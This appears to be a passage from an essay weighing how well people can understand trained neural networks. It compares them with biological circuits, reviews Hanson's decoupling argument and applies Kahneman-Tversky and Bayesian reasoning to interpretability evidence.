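The fifth step has a problem too. Everyone knows what a cat recogniser does and what it is good for, but programmers don't build one by writing rules for spotting cats. They write a short program that learns, which produces another network that nobody has explained. That is fine for Byrnes, who is interested in building AI, but it is less help to someone who wants to understand the circuit.

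Byrnes's argument gives reason to expect that people can name a circuit's function, but also to doubt that they can find its mechanism. Full understanding requires both, so the argument is a reason to doubt rather than expect that people can achieve it.

### The worm and the human

This reasoning underlies Byrnes's claim that the "key operating principles" of human intelligence will be easier to understand than those of a 100-neuron worm. A reader had objected that the phrase means something different for human intelligence than for the worm.

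Byrnes answered that the phrase meant the same thing both times, a description detailed enough to show how a system meets its design specification, but that the specifications were different. For human intelligence, the specification is a list of known abilities, such as learning a language or telling jokes. For the worm, it is everything that helps the animal leave descendants, and nobody has a list of those things. Suppose a neuron releases a molecule that slightly enlarges a tiny structure in the cell. This slightly changes how the worm twitches, which makes it a little harder for a predator to see in a certain light. The molecule may then be part of what the nervous system computes, or it may only be waste. There could be millions of such cases, and a quirk might matter only in a situation that arises once in a dozen generations.

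Byrnes agreed that, in a like-for-like comparison, a human nervous system is obviously harder to understand than a worm's. A particular behavior, such as fleeing from a predator, is much easier to understand in a worm than in a human.

The reader was right that the comparison uses two standards. Understanding the worm is taken to mean knowing why every detail is there, which is the most demanding test, while understanding the human only requires explaining some known abilities. The comparison is still useful for showing that a circuit with few parts can be hard to understand if nobody knows which of its effects matter.

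Trained networks mostly don't have this problem. A network's specification is the score it was trained to improve, and researchers can change any detail and measure whether the score moves, without waiting twelve generations for the result. They could still miss a quirk that affects only rare inputs.

### Hanson's decoupling argument

Byrnes's second step is that neurons have many side effects that could matter. Robin Hanson argued that most of them don't, in reply to the writer Tim Lee, who doubted that anyone could ever copy a brain in software. Lee pointed out that one computer can imitate another because engineers wrote a specification of which details count. The brain evolved without one, he argued, so anyone who simulates a brain has to guess what to leave out, and the small errors would grow as they do in a weather forecast.

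Hanson, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, answers that the weather is the wrong comparison, because nothing ever selected it to process signals:

1. A signal processor's job is to keep up a certain relation between its inputs and its outputs.
2. Physically, it can vary in vastly more ways than its signals do. It can warm up, vibrate or corrode.
3. If those variations leaked into the signals, they would spoil the relation. A good signal processor must therefore keep its signals largely separate from everything else about it.
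4. Evolution has selected brains for processing signals over millions of years, so brains should have this separation.
5. To copy a brain it is then enough to find the signals in each part and the way that part turns inputs into outputs, which is a tiny fraction of the physical detail.

Hanson's evidence is that 200,000 people had artificial ears when he wrote, and that these work well enough without simulating ear tissue. Brains also keep working after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug, even one that interferes with the chemicals neurons use to signal. Hanson allows an exception for some signal-processing methods that need random inputs, which a circuit can get from almost any physical noise.

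Lee replied that Hanson was now asking for some understanding of the brain, not just a scan. He added that biologists knew a great deal about proteins but still found it intractable to predict how they fold. Hanson responded that a protein isn't a signal processor either, and that nobody needs to understand the brain beyond having a decent model of each cell type.

Some findings about small circuits fit Hanson's view. The branches of the same crab neuron vary greatly in length between animals, apparently without harming the rhythm. Thompson's circuit is a counterexample, because it came to depend on physical quirks of its chip even though artificial evolution selected it for processing a signal. The separation seems to come from selection under varied conditions, which animals undergo and Thompson's circuit did not.

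The argument also can't be used to work out which physical details are the signals. For example, neuropeptides diffusing between a worm's cells look like background chemistry until somebody shows that they carry signals.

A larger limitation is that even nearly perfect decoupling doesn't guarantee that people can explain a network. An artificial network's weights give the same answers, apart from rounding, on any computer. The 16-neuron network has no hidden chemistry or stray capacitance, yet people still can't explain it. Decoupling makes a circuit easier to simulate, which is the weakest test of understanding. It can remove the side effects in Byrnes's second step, but it leaves the complicated interactions in the first.

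### Priors about trained networks

A prior is an estimate made before seeing evidence from the case itself. Optimists and pessimists about understanding trained networks both tend to take their priors from biology.

Optimists point out that evolution did nothing to make brains easy to study, yet people made progress with very poor tools. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner used electrodes far bigger than a neuron to find places in a rat's brain where an electric current acted as a reward. Researchers who study a trained network can read every number in it and rerun it as often as they like, so they ought to do much better. This is encouraging, but knowing where current is rewarding gives only a clue to the mechanism. One optimist wrote on the forum LessWrong that they had gone into biology expecting a mess and found far less of one. They thought trained networks had also turned out to have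 fairly simple internal structure, though seldom the structure researchers had guessed beforehand.

*The limited upside of interpretability* draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. It says biology is plausibly the best reference class for very large networks, and quotes Chris Olah, a leading researcher on explaining networks, who likens the elegance of machine learning to that of biology rather than physics. It argues that living systems are often computationally irreducible, so the only way to find out what they will do is to let them do it. It also cites Beckage and colleagues, ecologists who conjecture that predictions get worse as a system becomes more complex, up to a threshold that may come quite early. The essay says irreducibility doomed the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its parts up. That explanation is doubtful, because a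 critic quoted in the essay objected that the project was "radically premature", which leaves open whether a later attempt could work.

The essay also moves too quickly from saying that a system can't be predicted to saying that it can't be explained. Beckage and colleagues themselves say that ecologists can often explain a complex system's behaviour in hindsight, even when nobody could have predicted it. Some predictions are also possible. One reader observed that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess program, without running it, but that anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. The essay accepts that such broad predictions are possible, but says they are likely to be few.

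Both sides appeal to biology, but they have different successes and failures in mind. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had worked on explaining networks, hadn't found the simple structure that the optimist described. This researcher thought the work so far was evidence against both complete failure and easy success but left most of the range between them open, so people's views depended largely on priors or on evidence from other fields. That seems right for large networks, but for small ones researchers can at least get more direct evidence by studying a few more of them.

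### How far one opened circuit should move an estimate

Some questions about a circuit can be answered only by examining that circuit. Escape and release circuits produce almost the same rhythm, so a biologist cannot use records of other rhythms to determine which mechanism a particular crab is using. Similar cases also cannot show whether a given network has memorised its answers or found a rule. At best, they indicate how likely someone is to find the answer by examining the circuit or network itself.

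Usually, the first look is a short one. Suppose a researcher spends an afternoon with a network and comes away hopeful. Kahneman and Tversky have a formula for how much weight such an impression deserves:

estimate = class average + ρ × (impression − class average)

Here ρ measures how well impressions predict outcomes, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. When there are no records to calculate ρ from, they suggest asking how often the expert could correctly pick which of two cases will do better, then doubling that share and subtracting 1. Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If the publisher would rank 80 per cent of pairs correctly, ρ is about 0.6 and the estimate should be 8,800 copies.

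For circuits, again with invented numbers, suppose a year's work on a small network usually explains 60 per cent of its performance and a hopeful researcher expects 95. If first impressions rank only 60 per cent of pairs correctly, ρ is 0.2 and the estimate rises only from 60 to 67. The range of likely outcomes hardly shrinks either. Under standard assumptions, its width is √(1 − ρ²) times the width for the whole class, or 98 per cent when ρ is 0.2. When ρ is 0.4 it is still 92 per cent, a result that Kahneman and Tversky say many of their students found hard to believe. Nobody seems to have measured how good first impressions of circuits are.

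If people come to understand the circuit completely, that answers the question for this circuit, whatever the reference classes suggested. How much it should change the estimate for the next circuit depends partly on how much evidence there already was. An estimate of 50 per cent based on one success and one failure should rise to 67 per cent after another success, while one based on ten successes and ten failures should rise only to 52 per cent.

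How much can be inferred from one circuit also depends on why people chose it. Suppose people can explain either 80 per cent of small circuits or 20 per cent, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. If they pick a circuit at random and explain it, the probability that the higher figure is right rises from 50 to 80 per cent. But suppose they pick one that looks easy, of a kind they would explain 95 per cent of the time if the higher figure is right and 80 per cent of the time if the lower one is. A success then raises the probability only from 50 to 54 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 20 per cent.

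Trained networks are in roughly this position. Modular addition looked promising from the start, so explaining it is only weak evidence that people can understand circuits in general. ARC's 16-neuron network was also a favourable case, since it is small and fully accessible and its task is easy to state, so the failure to explain it is stronger evidence that they can't. The invented numbers overstate this evidence, though, because someone may still explain the network. The last few five-state machines went unresolved for decades before they were settled.

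Researchers could get a better estimate without a breakthrough. They could draw ten networks at random from a fixed collection such as AlgZoo, agree beforehand on how long to spend on each and what counts as success, and publish all ten results. They would then have a list of attempts that includes the failures, similar to Fox's.
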